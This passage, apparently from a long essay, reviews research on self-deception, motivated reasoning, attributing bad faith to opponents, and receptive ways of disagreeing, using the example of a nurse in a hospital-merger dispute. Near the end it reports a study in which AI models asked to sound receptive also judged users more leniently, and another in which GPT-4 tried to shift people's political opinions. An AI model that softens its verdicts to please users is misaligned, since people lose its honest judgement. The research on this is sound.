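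In a quicker and more ordinary case of self-deception, a philosopher reads accurate criticisms in a rejection letter and goes on thinking that her article is very good. If deceiving oneself works like deceiving someone else, she must believe both that the article is good and that it isn't, and fall for a trick she knows she is playing. To explain how this is possible, some philosophers divide the mind into parts that hide things from each other. Alfred Mele has a simpler answer. He argues that self-deceivers need neither an intention to deceive themselves nor contradictory beliefs. Their wishes need only bias how they treat the evidence, leaving them with a false belief that their evidence counts against. On this account, if the merger study is right, the nurse who reads it only for its weaknesses has deceived herself.

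### Deceiving oneself to persuade others

Von Hippel and Trivers (2011) argue in *The evolution and psychology of self-deception* that people evolved to deceive themselves because it helps them deceive others. Liars may give themselves away, and they have to work harder than people telling the truth. Listeners may also punish a liar more than someone who was honestly wrong. People who believe their own claims avoid all three problems, and they also seem more confident.

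If this is right, people should become more confident when they can gain by convincing others. *Deception and Self-Deception* (Schwardmann and van der Weele, 2019) tested this with 288 people in Munich, who took an intelligence test in anonymous groups of four. The researchers told half of them that they could earn €15 by persuading other participants, who played employers, that they had done well. Everyone then privately estimated how likely they were to be in the top two of their group, and honest estimates gave them the best chance of a small prize.

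Accurate estimates would have averaged 50%. People who expected to do some persuading averaged 62.0%, and the others 57.8%. This difference was barely statistically significant, and only because one person gave an unusually low estimate. But the researchers repeated the experiment with 400 more people and found a larger difference, 60.8% against 54.4%.

They also tested whether confidence makes people more persuasive. Before meeting the employers, each persuader received a hint about their result that had a 75% chance of being right, so some became more confident than others only by luck. Each extra percentage point of private confidence raised the employers' estimates by about 0.3 points, even though persuaders could say only one sentence, stating their chance of being in the top two. Soldà, Ke and colleagues (2020) similarly found that people who expected to persuade others overestimated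 their performance and looked for flattering feedback, and that the added confidence made them more persuasive.

### Debaters who come to believe their side

Those experiments were about people's opinions of themselves. In *Self-Persuasion*, Schwardmann, Tripodi and van der Weele (2021) tested whether the same thing happens with opinions about public questions. They went to four international debating competitions, where 473 debaters from 58 countries argued over 19 motions. The organisers assigned the sides at random, and the debaters had 15 minutes to prepare.

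The researchers surveyed debaters just before and after they spoke. In debates on whether to regret the European Union's freedom of movement, debaters estimated the probability that more than 35% of British people in a 2018 survey saw more disadvantages than advantages for Britain in the Schengen Area, Europe's passport-free zone. They also estimated how likely their side of the motion was to win most of the debates in other rooms, and divided money between a neutral charity and one connected with the motion. The table shows the gap between the two sides.

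| Measure | Gap before the debate | Gap after the debate |
|---|---|---|
| Belief in facts that suited one side | 7.2 points out of 100 | 5.1 points |
| Confidence in the side's case (online competitions only) | 6.9 points out of 100 | 7.9 points |
| Money for a charity that suited one side | 0.1 steps on a nine-step scale | 0.2 steps |

Before they knew their sides, the two groups gave the same answers to the factual questions. The gap in donations was statistically significant only after the debate. The other two gaps were about a quarter of a standard deviation, and the average effect across all three measures was about a fifth of the average in earlier laboratory studies.

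Debaters don't deceive listeners who know they are playing a role, but they seem to persuade themselves a little. They know their side was assigned at random, so they can't be treating the assignment as a sign that their side is right. The results fit the experiment in 39 laboratories, where writing an essay shifted students' opinions.

Raising the prize for accuracy from €5 to €50 did not change the gap in factual beliefs and did not clearly reduce the gap in confidence. The gap in factual beliefs was smaller among more experienced debaters, at about 4 points compared with 10 among the less experienced, but the gap in confidence was not. On the second day of the online competitions, the gap in factual beliefs was still about 80% as large as it had been just after the debates.

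Hearing the other side for an hour did not remove the effect either, although the debaters were listening. In the online competitions, the number of opposing arguments they could name rose from 2.8 to 3.5. But political disagreement between left-leaning and right-leaning debaters shrank from 4.6 points to 1.4 on the factual questions. Many of them had just argued against their own politics, so perhaps disagreement lasts longest when people keep arguing for the same side.

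The researchers could not tell whether the debaters' beliefs shifted to make them more convincing, as von Hippel and Trivers would expect, or as a by-product of preparation. Debaters thought of almost one more argument for their own side than for the other, and did not fully correct for their one-sided search. The researchers estimated that this accounted for 14% of the effect on factual beliefs and 44% of the effect on confidence. There is weak evidence that debaters whose beliefs happened to match their side received slightly better scores.

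The by-product explanation involves bias but perhaps no self-deception. Pinker (2011), in *Representations and Decision Rules in the Theory of Self-Deception*, argues that self-deception requires two pictures of the world, one accurate and one not, and that the part of the mind with the accurate picture must control what the other part knows. By this standard, a debater who has simply thought of more arguments for one side is not self-deceived, any more than an inaccurate thermostat is.

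Pinker accepts that self-deception can help people fool an audience, but not that people need it to motivate themselves. Suppose a venture has a 35% chance of success and is worth trying. Someone who acts only on chances above 50% would have to imagine a 70% chance, say. Someone willing to act on any chance above 30% could try it while knowing the true odds, and would not carry a false figure into other decisions. So the theory might explain why the nurse sounds certain at a public meeting, but not why she reassures herself at home. Von Hippel and Trivers replied in *Reflections on self-deception* (2011) that none of the objections from Pinker and other critics required major changes to their theory.

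### Beliefs that bring social rewards

People can also gain socially from a belief without deceiving anyone. In *Crony Beliefs*, an essay on his blog Melting Asphalt, Kevin Simler compares the mind to a company in a town where firms must hire the city council's relatives to get permits. The mayor's nephew is bad at his job, but the company protects him because he keeps the mayor friendly. Simler calls a belief a crony if its rewards come mainly from the impression it makes on other people. Other beliefs are useful because they are accurate. A father who has the wrong time for his daughter's football match is glad when a neighbour corrects him, because he would otherwise miss it.

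A crony belief, which is held for its social rewards, can still be true, and a belief can be useful both socially and as a guide to action. Simler suggests some signs of a crony belief, such as an urge to advertise it, anger when someone challenges it, and reluctance to bet on it. He also argues that part of the mind must be dimly aware of which beliefs are cronies, since a company that didn't know which employee it had hired for his connections would soon dismiss him. If so, even a sincere group member is partly aware of why she defends her group's position.

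That conclusion doesn't follow from the comparison. A mind could protect a belief just because doubting it feels unpleasant, without any record of why. The results of the betting test are also mixed for a belief that looks like an obvious crony. In Graham and Yair's experiment, some Republicans who had predicted that Trump would stay in office gave up the prediction when they had to bet, but most didn't.

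Simler then argues from incentives, much as Kahan does, that almost everyone with a confident opinion about climate change holds a crony belief. But people hold many accurate beliefs that they will never use, such as the distance to the Moon, because they trust whoever told them. The lack of a practical reward for being right doesn't show that social rewards produced the belief.

The philosopher Eric Funkhouser argues that some beliefs signal the believer's loyalties or character to other people. Kahan's argument explains why the nurse would say the right things but not why she would believe them, and Funkhouser's helps to fill that gap. If her friends can detect half-heartedness, believing the campaign's claim is the surest way to signal that she is on their side. The signal may be honest, since she really is loyal. Another philosopher, Daniel Williams, proposes that people form some beliefs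 because they unconsciously expect others to reward them for it. In both accounts she holds the belief sincerely, although she might not hold it without the audience.

John Wentworth objects to explanations of this kind in the blog post *Why Motivated Reasoning?*. His example is playing a computer game late at night, with nobody to impress, and persuading himself that going to bed half an hour late won't matter. People also make excuses when an apology would plainly be received better, so their reasoning harms them socially. Wentworth concludes that motivated reasoning can exist without being useful. In his model, a part of the mind that wants pleasant things now looks for thoughts that will get past a newer part that plans ahead, and evolution hasn't had time to correct the problem.

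Wentworth relies on everyday examples rather than experiments, and one reader replied that gamblers who overrate their lottery tickets seem to gain nothing in the short term. Wentworth's examples show that some motivated reasoning happens without an audience. They are less of a problem for theories about group positions, because claims that members are expected to make nearly always have an audience. This suggests that people can bias their reasoning for private comfort, and that groups give them additional reasons to do it.

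### Beliefs for particular occasions

Suppose the nurse tells every rally that the small unit is safer, and feels that she means it. Then her pregnant sister asks where to give birth, and the nurse recommends the large hospital in the city without hesitating. She doesn't feel like a hypocrite, because she never thinks about the two remarks together.

Her attitude at rallies resembles what the philosopher Neil Van Leeuwen calls religious credence, which he distinguishes from factual belief. Factual beliefs guide people in every setting, serve as background to the rest of their thinking, and tend to give way to contrary evidence. A credence guides people mainly in particular settings, such as a church service, and doesn't give way to evidence in the same way. In some respects it resembles make-believe, in which a child serves mud as pie while knowing that it is mud. But Van Leeuwen doesn't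 regard religious people as frauds, since a credence can be central to who they are.

Neil Levy, also a philosopher, replied that ordinary factual beliefs depend on their setting too. A man who knows that a bridge is closed may still drive towards it because he is thinking about something else. On Levy's view, the nurse may have an ordinary belief that comes to mind at rallies but not when she advises her sister. She could correct the inconsistency if someone pointed it out, and her failure to notice it would not show that she had a special kind of attitude.

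Group positions probably include some of each. Bullock and Lenz's evidence that Republicans were less likely to enrol in health insurance under Obama's reforms suggests that political beliefs can guide costly decisions, as factual beliefs do. One conversation with her sister isn't enough to decide the nurse's case, since the nurse may also think her sister's pregnancy is unusually risky.

Philosophers of self-deception have made similar proposals. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, some hold that self-deceivers pretend or imagine that the comforting claim is true without believing it, and others say that they are somewhere between believing and not believing. These proposals remove part of the puzzle, since people can choose to pretend but can't simply choose to believe. But they also mean there may be no exact answer to whether the nurse believes what she says at rallies.

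### People who approve of their own bias

Kunda and many other psychologists assumed that people want to see themselves as objective, so bias works only if they don't notice it. A series of studies by Corey Cusimano and Tania Lombrozo has challenged this. Participants sometimes felt justified in believing something morally desirable even when they thought they lacked the evidence for it. When their reasoning leaned in a morally desirable direction, they recognised the influence of their values and still thought they had reasoned as they should. For instance, someone might think that a loyal friend should give an accused person more benefit of the doubt than a stranger would.

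The doctoral thesis *Believe What You Will* (Jettinghoff, 2025) reports ten studies of people's everyday ethics of belief. Many participants approved of letting social, emotional and especially moral goals influence what they believed about facts. Only those who approved of social and emotional bias showed signs of a self-serving bias. But even people who valued evidence above all else were more willing to count an anecdote as evidence when it supported a conclusion they had a moral reason to want.

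Jettinghoff also uses the way people treat weak evidence to argue against the view that those who resist unwelcome evidence are only relying on what they already know. Prior knowledge can justify examining a surprising study closely, but it less clearly justifies treating an anecdote or one non-expert's opinion as evidence. It might justify this a little, because a story is more believable if it fits what one already thinks. But whether an anecdote counts as evidence at all shouldn't depend on which side it helps.

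The link between approving of bias and being biased does not show which came first. People who had noticed their own habits might have adopted a principle that excused them. People can also approve of bias in general without noticing their own at the time. Even so, these studies seriously challenge the assumption that pointing out a bias will embarrass people into correcting it. If the nurse believes that a good campaigner should trust her colleagues over an outside study, she may agree that she is biased and see no reason to change.

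### What a person has to know

The word "aware" can therefore mean several things, and each makes a different contribution to whether the nurse is insincere.

| What she knows | Example | Is she insincere? |
|---|---|---|
| That the claim is probably false | She accepts the study and tells the meeting that the unit is safer | Yes |
| That her judgement is biased | She admits that she is hostile to anything the managers like, and still thinks the study is weak | Not if she says what she thinks |
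| That she has not looked | She leaves the study unread and says that she doesn't trust it | Only if she implies that she has read it |

People can know about a bias and still have it. In the online debating competitions, the judges, many of them experienced debaters, predicted an average gap of 10.5 points in factual beliefs, and the actual gap was 7.8. So people who know the activity well expect debaters to talk themselves into their side, and the debaters do it anyway. But the judges' predictions were about debaters in general. A debater could agree with them and still think that her own side had the better case.

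Unlike ego defence and group defence, self-aware insincerity is defined by the speaker's knowledge that she is misrepresenting what she thinks. Someone who knows that she is biased, or that she has avoided the evidence, is not insincere in this sense unless she claims otherwise. Ego defence and group defence can occur with any of these kinds of knowledge or with none.

Knowing that a claim is false is also a matter of degree. Mele's description of a self-deceiver includes someone who consciously thinks there is a significant chance that she is wrong. If the nurse puts the chance that the unit is safer at 70%, she can honestly tell the meeting that she believes it is, but she would be insincere if she said there was no doubt. At 40%, she would be insincere if she said she believed it, but she could honestly say the question is still open.

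Pinker's hidden accurate picture would not make her insincere, because she can't misreport knowledge she has no access to. The dim awareness that Simler describes and the teacher's fading memory of the correction are harder cases. The teacher is still being insincere if the correction crosses his mind as he quotes the figure. But if he would remember it only when someone asked where the figure came from, he isn't lying at that moment, though he may be to blame for letting himself forget.

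## Telling the motives apart, and the mistake of assuming bad faith

Only the retired teacher could say whether the correction crossed his mind as he quoted the old survival rate. Other people can't see the nurse's reasons for calling the merger study flawed, either. She might say that its hospitals were nothing like theirs because she believes it, because she is protecting her pride, her friendships or the campaign, or because she has accepted the study and doesn't want to admit it. She would say the same thing in all five cases, so the colleague who showed her the study can't tell from the remark alone which explanation is right.

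### What might change her answer

The colleague could learn more by noticing when her answer changes. Greenberg, in *Three ways of updating your beliefs, in light of new evidence*, suggests that the mind weighs a belief's accuracy against its pleasantness and later consequences, and that the strongest consideration prevails. Someone whose family would disown her for believing something terrible about her father feels anxious while she considers the evidence, and dismissing it rewards her with relief. If this is right, a belief should weaken when the drawback that kept someone from giving it up is removed, but not when some other drawback is.

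The table applies this idea to the nurse. She sincerely doubts the study in every row except the last, where she has already accepted it. An asterisk marks a prediction that experiments support in at least one setting, and a dagger marks one for which the results conflict or have another good explanation. Unmarked predictions are conjecture.

| Why she resists | Campaigners or outsiders listening | Privacy | A real stake in being right | A different speaker | A way to concede without loss |
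|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary disagreement | Same answer to both | Same answer | Checks more carefully, may keep her view | Listens more to someone she trusts† | Same answer |
| Ego defence | Same answer to both | Still resists, because she would have to admit it to herself† | Judges the study more fairly* | Easier from someone who won't gloat | Resists less† |
| Defence of her standing | Firmest in front of campaigners* | More open to the study† | Little change unless it outweighs her friendships | Easier from a respected campaigner† | Resists less if she hears that her friends wouldn't mind* |
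| Defence of the group | Firmest in front of outsiders† | More open with someone who will keep it quiet | Little change unless the campaign would pay for the mistake | Easier from a campaigner than from a manager* | Resists less if the managers can't use it |
| Insincerity | Tells each audience what suits her purpose | Admits it to a confidant† | Drops the claim when it costs her† | No change, because she already accepts the study | Depends on what she is protecting |

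The best way to tell the two kinds of group defence apart is to compare how firmly someone argues in front of different audiences. The nurse should be firmest in front of her friends if she fears for her place in the campaign, and in front of the managers if she fears for the campaign itself. Hornsey's experiments on criticism of a group support parts of this, but they did not test the same person in front of both audiences.

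Changing the speaker is less useful, because nearly every explanation predicts that she will listen more to someone she trusts. It is also hard to change the speaker without changing the message. In *Challenging Partisan Expectations Reduces Political Polarization* (2026), people talked with chatbots from their own political side or the other, which either agreed or disagreed with them. Most people noticed whether the chatbot agreed with them, but some didn't, possibly because the chatbots disagreed so politely.

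The evidence is mixed on whether people answer differently in private. Students in Braghieri's study gave different answers when others might see them, but people in experiments like Asch's conformed as much in private as in public. Graham and Yair also found no clear change in belief in the stolen-election claim when they hid people's answers.

The evidence on stakes comes mainly from studies that pay survey respondents, and these can't show whether people stopped lying or thought harder. The clearest result on ego defence is Zimmermann's, but it concerned test scores rather than a group position.

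Suppose the colleague thinks all five explanations equally likely and asks the nurse about the study over lunch. He guesses that she would concede the point 10% of the time if she honestly disagreed or was protecting her pride, 40% if she was protecting her standing or the campaign, and 80% if she was insincere. If she concedes, the probability that she was insincere at the meeting rises from 20% to 44%, so he would still probably be wrong to call her a liar. If she doesn't, the probability falls to 6%.

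How quickly someone concedes might be another clue. Someone who already accepts the study can drop her objection at once, while someone who sincerely doubts it needs time to read it again. But people also concede quickly to be polite.

Researchers can assign people to groups at random, which the colleague can't do. The Association for Psychological Science's *Is Information or Motivation to Blame for Partisan Beliefs?* describes how Hubeny and colleagues gave more than 600 Americans a fake personality test and randomly put them on Team Spain, Team Greece or no team. Participants then judged statements, some of them flattering to Spain. Because the teams were random, neither should have known more than the other to begin with. The nurse was not assigned to the campaign at random, so her knowledge and her loyalty will always be hard to separate.

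### How people judge their opponents' motives

Most people don't run such tests and rely on their impressions instead. Lee Ross and Andrew Ward's 1996 theory of naive realism suggests why these impressions are often unkind. People assume they see the world as it is, so they expect reasonable people with the same information to agree with them. If someone doesn't, they conclude that the person is ill-informed, irrational or biased.

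In a 2005 study by Glenn Reeder and colleagues, people who opposed a war attributed more selfish motives to those behind it than its supporters did, according to the abstract reprinted in Bakadesuyo's *Are people who disagree with you inherently evil?* The researchers found a similar bias on issues such as abortion and gay marriage, but mainly among people highly involved in the issue. *None Evil or All Evil?*, on the blog Overcoming Bias, quotes Reeder as saying that we find it hard to accept that people who disagree with us reached their conclusions in good faith. If the bias depends on involvement, the campaigners and the managers are probably worse at judging each other's motives than anyone else in town.

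Some of the tendency to assume bad faith may have nothing to do with taking sides. In *The Worst-Motive Fallacy*, Walmsley and O'Madagain (2020) gave 323 people stories about fictional characters. Participants expected the characters to act on their worst motive and to make worse choices than the participants would have made themselves.

Kathleen Kennedy and Emily Pronin argued in 2008 that suspicion of bias can be self-reinforcing. In their studies, people saw those who disagreed with them as biased, and participants prompted to see an adversary as biased responded more combatively. This made them look more biased to the other side.

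Waytz, Young and Ginges (2014), in *Motive attribution asymmetry for love vs. hate drives intractable conflict*, asked people in two conflicts how much each side acted out of love for its own group and how much out of hatred for the other. They surveyed 285 American Democrats and Republicans, 497 Israelis and 1,266 Palestinians. The American survey used different questions from the other two, so its ratings can't be compared with theirs.

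| Who was judging | Own side: love | Own side: hate | Other side: love | Other side: hate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Democrats and Republicans | 4.47 | 3.63 | 3.53 | 4.56 |
| Israelis | 3.10 | 2.30 | 2.23 | 3.27 |
| Palestinians | 3.34 | 3.29 | 2.77 | 3.45 |

Every group thought its own side was motivated more by love than by hate, and the other side more by hate than by love, though Palestinians rated the two motives almost equally for their own side. In a further survey, Israelis who attributed Palestinian violence more to hate were somewhat less willing to negotiate (correlation −0.23).

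The two sides can't both be right, but the ratings don't show which is wrong. People may be too harsh about their opponents, too generous about themselves, or both. Waytz and colleagues use "bias" to mean a tendency in the answers, not an error.

The researchers also offered some Americans money for judging the other party accurately. People who weren't offered money rated the other party 5.27 for hate and 3.89 for love, while those who were gave ratings of 4.35 and 4.70 and were slightly more optimistic about resolving the conflict. This suggests that people can judge opponents more kindly when they have a reason to, but some may only have guessed that the researchers would count the kinder answer as correct.

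Hughes and Stewart (2025), in *The influence of perceived threat on the motive attribution asymmetry bias*, found that people who felt more threatened by the other party judged its motives more harshly, but judged their own party's motives no differently. This held in two American samples of about 640 people each, and again three months later among the 500 members of the second sample they could retest. The threat could have caused the harsh judgements, or people could have felt threatened because they already thought the other party was full of hate.

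Other research suggests a milder judgement, that people see their opponents as unintelligent more than immoral. Hartman, Hester and Gray (2022), in *People See Political Opponents as More Stupid Than Evil*, asked 481 Americans how many liberals and conservatives fitted twelve unflattering descriptions, from 1 for almost no one to 7 for almost everyone. People gave the other side an average of 4.44 for descriptions of unintelligence and 3.67 for descriptions of immorality. They gave their own side 2.75 and 2.46. Liberals and conservatives both showed this pattern, and three further studies, one with a representative sample, found the same ordering.

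Polls give conflicting results on whether partisans see their opponents more as immoral or as unintelligent. In a Pew Research Center poll, 55% of Republicans called Democrats more immoral than the average American, and 36% called them more unintelligent. Among Democrats, 47% called Republicans more immoral and 38% called them more unintelligent. But in an Axios poll, both parties chose "ignorant" for their opponents more often than "evil". Pew's comparison with the average American may explain part of the difference, since about half of Americans lean towards the other party. Hartman told PsyPost, in *Democrats and Republicans see each other as more stupid than evil* (2022), that the ordering might vanish or reverse on particular issues.

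These results are compatible with those of Waytz and colleagues, because someone can think her opponents mostly foolish and still overestimate how much they hate her. The descriptions of unintelligence also included "don't appreciate facts" and "can't be reasoned with", which would fit a stupid person no better than a clever one defending a position.

People also exaggerate how negatively their opponents see them. Hartman and colleagues found that Democrats and Republicans knew that each side saw the other as more unintelligent than immoral, but overestimated how negative those views were. *Misperceptions about out-partisans' democratic values may erode democracy* cites research in which each party greatly overestimated how much the other disliked and dehumanized it, which made people dislike the other party more in return.

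### Whether opponents mean what they say

Fewer studies have asked whether people think their opponents are sincere. *Hanlon's Razor* (Ballantyne and Ditto, 2021) describes work by Reeder in which participants were wary of hidden motives in the opposition but also tended to doubt that the opposition knew its own motives. So people may suspect opponents of fooling themselves as well as of lying.

*Correcting Misperceptions at a Glance* (2025) showed Americans charts of what the other party's members really thought, to correct exaggerated impressions. Some participants refused to believe the charts, and 26 mentioned a lack of trust. One wrote, "I believe the Republicans lied on their surveys." Researchers usually worry that survey answers make partisans look more extreme than they are, but this participant suspected Republicans of making themselves look more moderate. Survey results could not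 easily change the mind of someone who thinks that.

Suspecting someone of pretence can do more harm than knowing that he disagrees. *Unequal treatment toward copartisans versus non-copartisans is reduced* describes an experiment in which participants decided how to treat a partner who might be lying about his party. When the partner claimed to share their party, about 70% of participants believed him. Of those who didn't, only 24% treated him equitably, compared with 41% of participants whose partner claimed to belong to the other party. An honest member of the nurse's own side could therefore be treated worse than an open opponent if people wrongly thought he was pretending.

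### What to presume

Hanlon's Razor is the rule never to attribute to malice what stupidity adequately explains. Ballantyne and Ditto consider whether it is good advice. Since people tend to see too much malice in their opponents, the rule could make their judgements more accurate. But it can mislead them when an opponent does have bad motives, and such an opponent can exploit it by pretending to be confused. Someone using the rule also assumes that the other person is the one who is wrong. Ballantyne and Ditto suggest that people should first examine their own competence and motives.

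The rule doesn't fit defensive reasoning very well. Ballantyne and Ditto count pride as a form of malice and lack of information as a form of stupidity. So the colleague would check whether the nurse knows something about the hospitals, or has missed something in the study, before deciding that she is proud. He may not be able to work this out just by thinking, because he doesn't know how she reached her opinion. Ballantyne and Ditto call this a method blind spot and suggest asking the other person.

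In Slate Star Codex's *Caution On Bias Arguments* (2019), Scott Alexander argues that accusations of bias are too easy to make. Someone who wants to colonize the Moon may be influenced by decades of science fiction films, and someone who opposes it may just dislike technology. People also notice mainly the biases that hurt their own side. In one study, pro-Israel and pro-Palestinian viewers watched the same video, which its makers had tried to keep neutral, and each group thought it favoured the other side.

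Alexander also points out that the person with the most at stake is often the best informed. A teacher arguing with a plumber about teachers' pay has more to gain and knows more about teaching. People can therefore call an interested party, such as the nurse, biased when she disagrees with them and an expert when she agrees.

He makes exceptions for measurable biases, for cases where a less biased source exists, and for accusations that contain surprising information, such as that a drug's manufacturer ran the trial. He would also listen to a well-meaning friend who raised a possible bias in private. If the managers did pay for the merger study, for example, the campaigners could fairly say so and ask for independent research, but calling the nurse loyal would tell nobody anything new.

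In *Assume Bad Faith*, Zack M. Davis reaches a similar practical conclusion from a much more pessimistic premise. He defines bad faith as having real reasons that differ from one's apparent ones, and thinks this is normal. If two friends disagree about the date of a concert and one has just checked the website, the disagreement ends at once. Most disagreements that people care about don't end this way, so he infers that people usually have some motive besides finding the right answer.

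Davis imagines a factory owner who wants to build on a wetland and an environmental group that wants to stop him. The regulator can protect birds but not wetlands, so the two sides argue about whether a gas from the factory makes birds sad. Neither cares much about the answer, but the public ends up with worse information about the gas. The hospital dispute could be similar. If the health authority will listen only to arguments about patient safety, people who mainly worry about the journey to the next hospital will argue about safety instead.

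According to Davis, people can either answer the argument and treat the speaker's intentions as off the subject, or openly question each other's motives. He thinks most people should usually stick to the argument, because questioning motives is hard to do well. If someone does raise a motive, it should be a specific one that the other person can answer. "You are worried that the managers will quote you" gives the nurse something to respond to, unlike "you are arguing in bad faith."

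Davis infers too much from persistent disagreement. The friends agree quickly because they both trust the website. People who start from different priors or trust different sources can go on disagreeing honestly, as one of his readers objected. Another reader thought Davis had overlooked a purpose of the advice to assume good faith, which is to stop distrust from escalating. Kennedy and Pronin's results support that reader.

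Davis also argues that whether a speaker is lying or biased hardly matters to someone deciding what to believe, because a false report misleads just as much either way. He grants one important difference, that a biased person will often give way to a good enough argument, while a liar won't until someone catches him. This matters a great deal to the colleague, who has to decide whether to keep explaining the study.

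Never mentioning motives is also a problem, because people who distort a discussion could go on doing it. The blog post *Bad intent is a disposition, not a feeling* (2017) argues that people should be free to point out such patterns publicly, and that they can do so without calling anyone a bad person. But a reminder about good faith can itself be an accusation. Wikipedia's essay *Assume the assumption of good faith* observes that editors in heated disputes often tell others to assume good faith, and warns them not to conclude too quickly that the others aren't already doing so.

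It is reasonable to start by presuming that people believe what they say, but not that they are impartial. The survey experiments suggest that most people who endorse even their party's least plausible claims mean it, and there is fairly strong evidence that wishes and loyalties affect judgement. The presumption of sincerity is weaker for someone speaking in front of her group, because those surveys were mostly anonymous, and weaker still for a paid spokesman. Specific evidence of insincerity should override it, such as an email in which the nurse tells a friend that the study is right.

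### Why a motive does not refute a claim

Even if the colleague proves that the nurse is protecting her friends, he has learned nothing about whether the hospitals in the study were like the one in town. Philosophers use the term "genetic fallacy" for treating a claim's origin as proof that it is true or false.

The managers have a motive for saying that the unit is less safe than a merged one, and the campaigners have a motive for saying that it is at least as safe. One of these claims must be true, so having a motive for making a claim does not make it false.

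A speaker's motive can change how much her remark counts as evidence, as the odds formula shows. Suppose a listener starts with even odds that the hospitals differed in a way that matters. He thinks the nurse is four times as likely to say so if it is true as if it is false, so her remark moves his odds to 4 to 1. If he then learns that she would have said it whether or not it was true, the likelihood ratio becomes 1 and his odds return to even. They don't fall lower, because her remark would count against the claim only if she were more likely to make it when it was false.

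A speaker's motive stops mattering once her listener no longer has to rely on her word. If her argument depends on how many beds each hospital had, for example, he can look up the numbers, which her loyalty does not affect.

A motive can still provide indirect evidence. If the campaigners have searched the study for flaws for months and can object only to the size of the hospitals, he might reasonably infer that it has no worse flaws. But he can infer this only if their best objection is weak, and he has to examine the objection to find that out.

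Alexander thinks people gain most from looking for bias in themselves, because they know their own history and can try to correct the bias. He suspected that he was biased against communism because many communists he had met had been nasty to him, so he read more communist books and looked for good communist arguments. If the nurse realises that she would have rejected any study that favoured a merger, she has a good reason to read this one again. She may still conclude that the hospitals were too different, and she could be right.

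## How to discuss a question when people are defending something

The colleague who has lunch with the nurse can't be sure why she resists the merger study. If she is protecting her self-image, he could make it less embarrassing for her to concede. If she is protecting her group or her place in it, he could talk to her where her friends can't hear, or let a fellow campaigner raise the study with her. If she already accepts the study, explaining it again won't help, and he should think instead about the people who listen to her.

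Researchers have tested most of these approaches, but usually by trying one approach on everybody. No trial appears to have identified what each person was defending and then compared a reply that suits that motive with one that doesn't. The advice to match the approach to the motive is therefore an inference from how each kind of resistance is supposed to work.

Some of the trials measured whether people had changed their opinion, while others measured only whether they thought better of the person who disagreed with them, though an approach can achieve either one without the other.

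### Acknowledging her view first

A person who feels foolish about being wrong should find it easier to concede to someone who treats her view as reasonable. One way to do this is conversational receptiveness, which means using language that shows a willingness to engage thoughtfully with opposing views. Yeomans, Minson and colleagues (2020), in *Conversational receptiveness*, built an algorithm that recognises it from the words people use. A receptive speaker says what he has understood, mentions points of agreement, softens claims with words like "perhaps", and avoids words like "can't" and "don't".

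The colleague doesn't have to give up his own view. He might tell the nurse that he sees her point about the size of the hospitals and agrees people need a unit they can reach, but still thinks they can learn something about their own unit from the study.

Government executives discussing contentious policies thought more highly of partners whom the algorithm rated as receptive, and were more willing to work with them. The partners' own opinions of how receptive they had been did not predict this. In another study, Yeomans and colleagues found that Wikipedia editors who wrote receptively were less likely to receive personal attacks from editors who disagreed with them. Readers also considered messages more persuasive if the writer had followed a short set of instructions based on the algorithm, though a reader can call a message persuasive without changing her mind.

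*Conversational receptiveness transmits between parties and bridges ideological conflict* describes larger experiments. In the main one, 729 liberals and conservatives replied to a message from someone on the other side, about half of them after learning the technique. People on the same political side as the original message then rated the writers of the replies, without knowing who had been trained. Some raters had to answer the writer first, and others only read the reply.

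| What readers rated, from 1 to 5 | Untrained writers | Trained writers |
|---|---|---|
| The writer, by readers who answered | 2.52 | 3.07 |
| The writer, by readers who only read | 2.74 | 3.28 |
| The writer's political side, by readers who answered | 2.17 | 2.25 |
| The writer's political side, by readers who only read | 2.26 | 2.34 |

The ratings combined how trustworthy, reasonable and likeable people seemed with how willing readers were to deal with them again. Training raised readers' ratings of the writer by about half a standard deviation, and their ratings of the writer's side by less than a tenth of one. Readers' answers also became slightly more receptive.

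In an exploratory analysis, expressions of agreement and acknowledgement accounted for about 40% of the improvement in the writers' ratings, while softening words such as "maybe" and "I think" accounted for only about 4%. So if the colleague does only one thing, he should probably say what he agrees with.

These experiments did not test whether anyone's opinion changed. *Beyond persuasion* (Minson, Hagmann and Luo, 2023) tested this with arguments about COVID-19 vaccines. The researchers taught some supporters of vaccination to be receptive and told others to be as persuasive as possible. The two groups were equally persuasive, but hesitant readers found the receptive writers more reasonable and trustworthy, and were more willing to talk again.

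Some evidence of changed minds comes from a Reddit forum where people post an opinion, invite others to argue with it, and award a "delta" to any reply that changes their view. *Change My View?* (2026) found that replies that began with a concession or an effort to build rapport were markedly more likely to earn a delta than replies that began with a refutation or a barrage of facts. However, writers chose how to begin their replies, and those who concede points may also argue better. People who ask strangers to change their minds are also probably less defensive than the nurse.

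Trying to sound receptive can also change the speaker's judgement, an effect researchers have seen in AI models. In *Receptiveness, Not Sycophancy*, Isley, Gaebler and colleagues (2026) studied replies to people who had described a personal conflict and asked whether they were in the wrong. When two models were told only to be more receptive, they also judged the person asking more leniently. When the models first reached a verdict and then reworded it, the verdicts hardly changed.

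The researchers didn't test whether people make the same mistake, but it would be easy to make over lunch. The colleague should decide what he thinks of the merger study before he considers how to say it.

In the same paper, 200 people compared blunt replies by Reddit users with receptive versions that still told the person they were in the wrong. They rated the receptive versions 1.5 points higher out of 7 and expected the person to be more likely to listen, though they were guessing how somebody else would react.

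These trials don't show that receptiveness works by protecting people's pride. A courteous opponent also seems more trustworthy, which gives even people with honest doubts a good reason to listen. Self-affirmation was a more direct test of the pride explanation, and attempts to use it on political questions have mostly failed.

### Leaving her room to concede

The colleague could also be the first to concede a point. *Attitudes in an interpersonal context*, a review of research on persuasion between people, reports a finding that people who acknowledge being persuaded by a partner become more likely to persuade that partner in return. If he thinks the nurse has made a good point about the size of the hospitals, he should say so.

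If the study appeared after she gave her speeches, he could also point that out, because it means she was not careless. This should make it easier for her to change her mind, since she wouldn't have to decide that her earlier judgement was poor. That is a guess based on how ego defence is supposed to work, and it needs testing.

### Asking questions, then giving evidence

Questions might suit a proud person better than rebuttals, because she can treat her conclusion as her own idea. The review also reports that when people who disagreed online asked each other to say more about their views, the person answering liked the questioner better and became more receptive.

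Motivational interviewing takes this further. In this counselling method, the interviewer draws out a person's own experiences and doubts instead of arguing. Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025), in *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, expected it to be the best way to change political opinions. They tested it in two experiments with about 1,800 Americans each, one on immigration and the other on teachers' political views in the classroom.

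OpenAI's GPT-4 tried to move each participant away from their initial opinion. Some participants read a single general argument, and others read one tailored to their background. The rest had a six-turn conversation in which the model either argued with them or conducted a motivational interview. Most approaches moved opinions by 2.5 to 4 percentage points compared with control groups. The interview was often the weakest, and on immigration it had no clear effect. Tailoring the argument made no clear difference.

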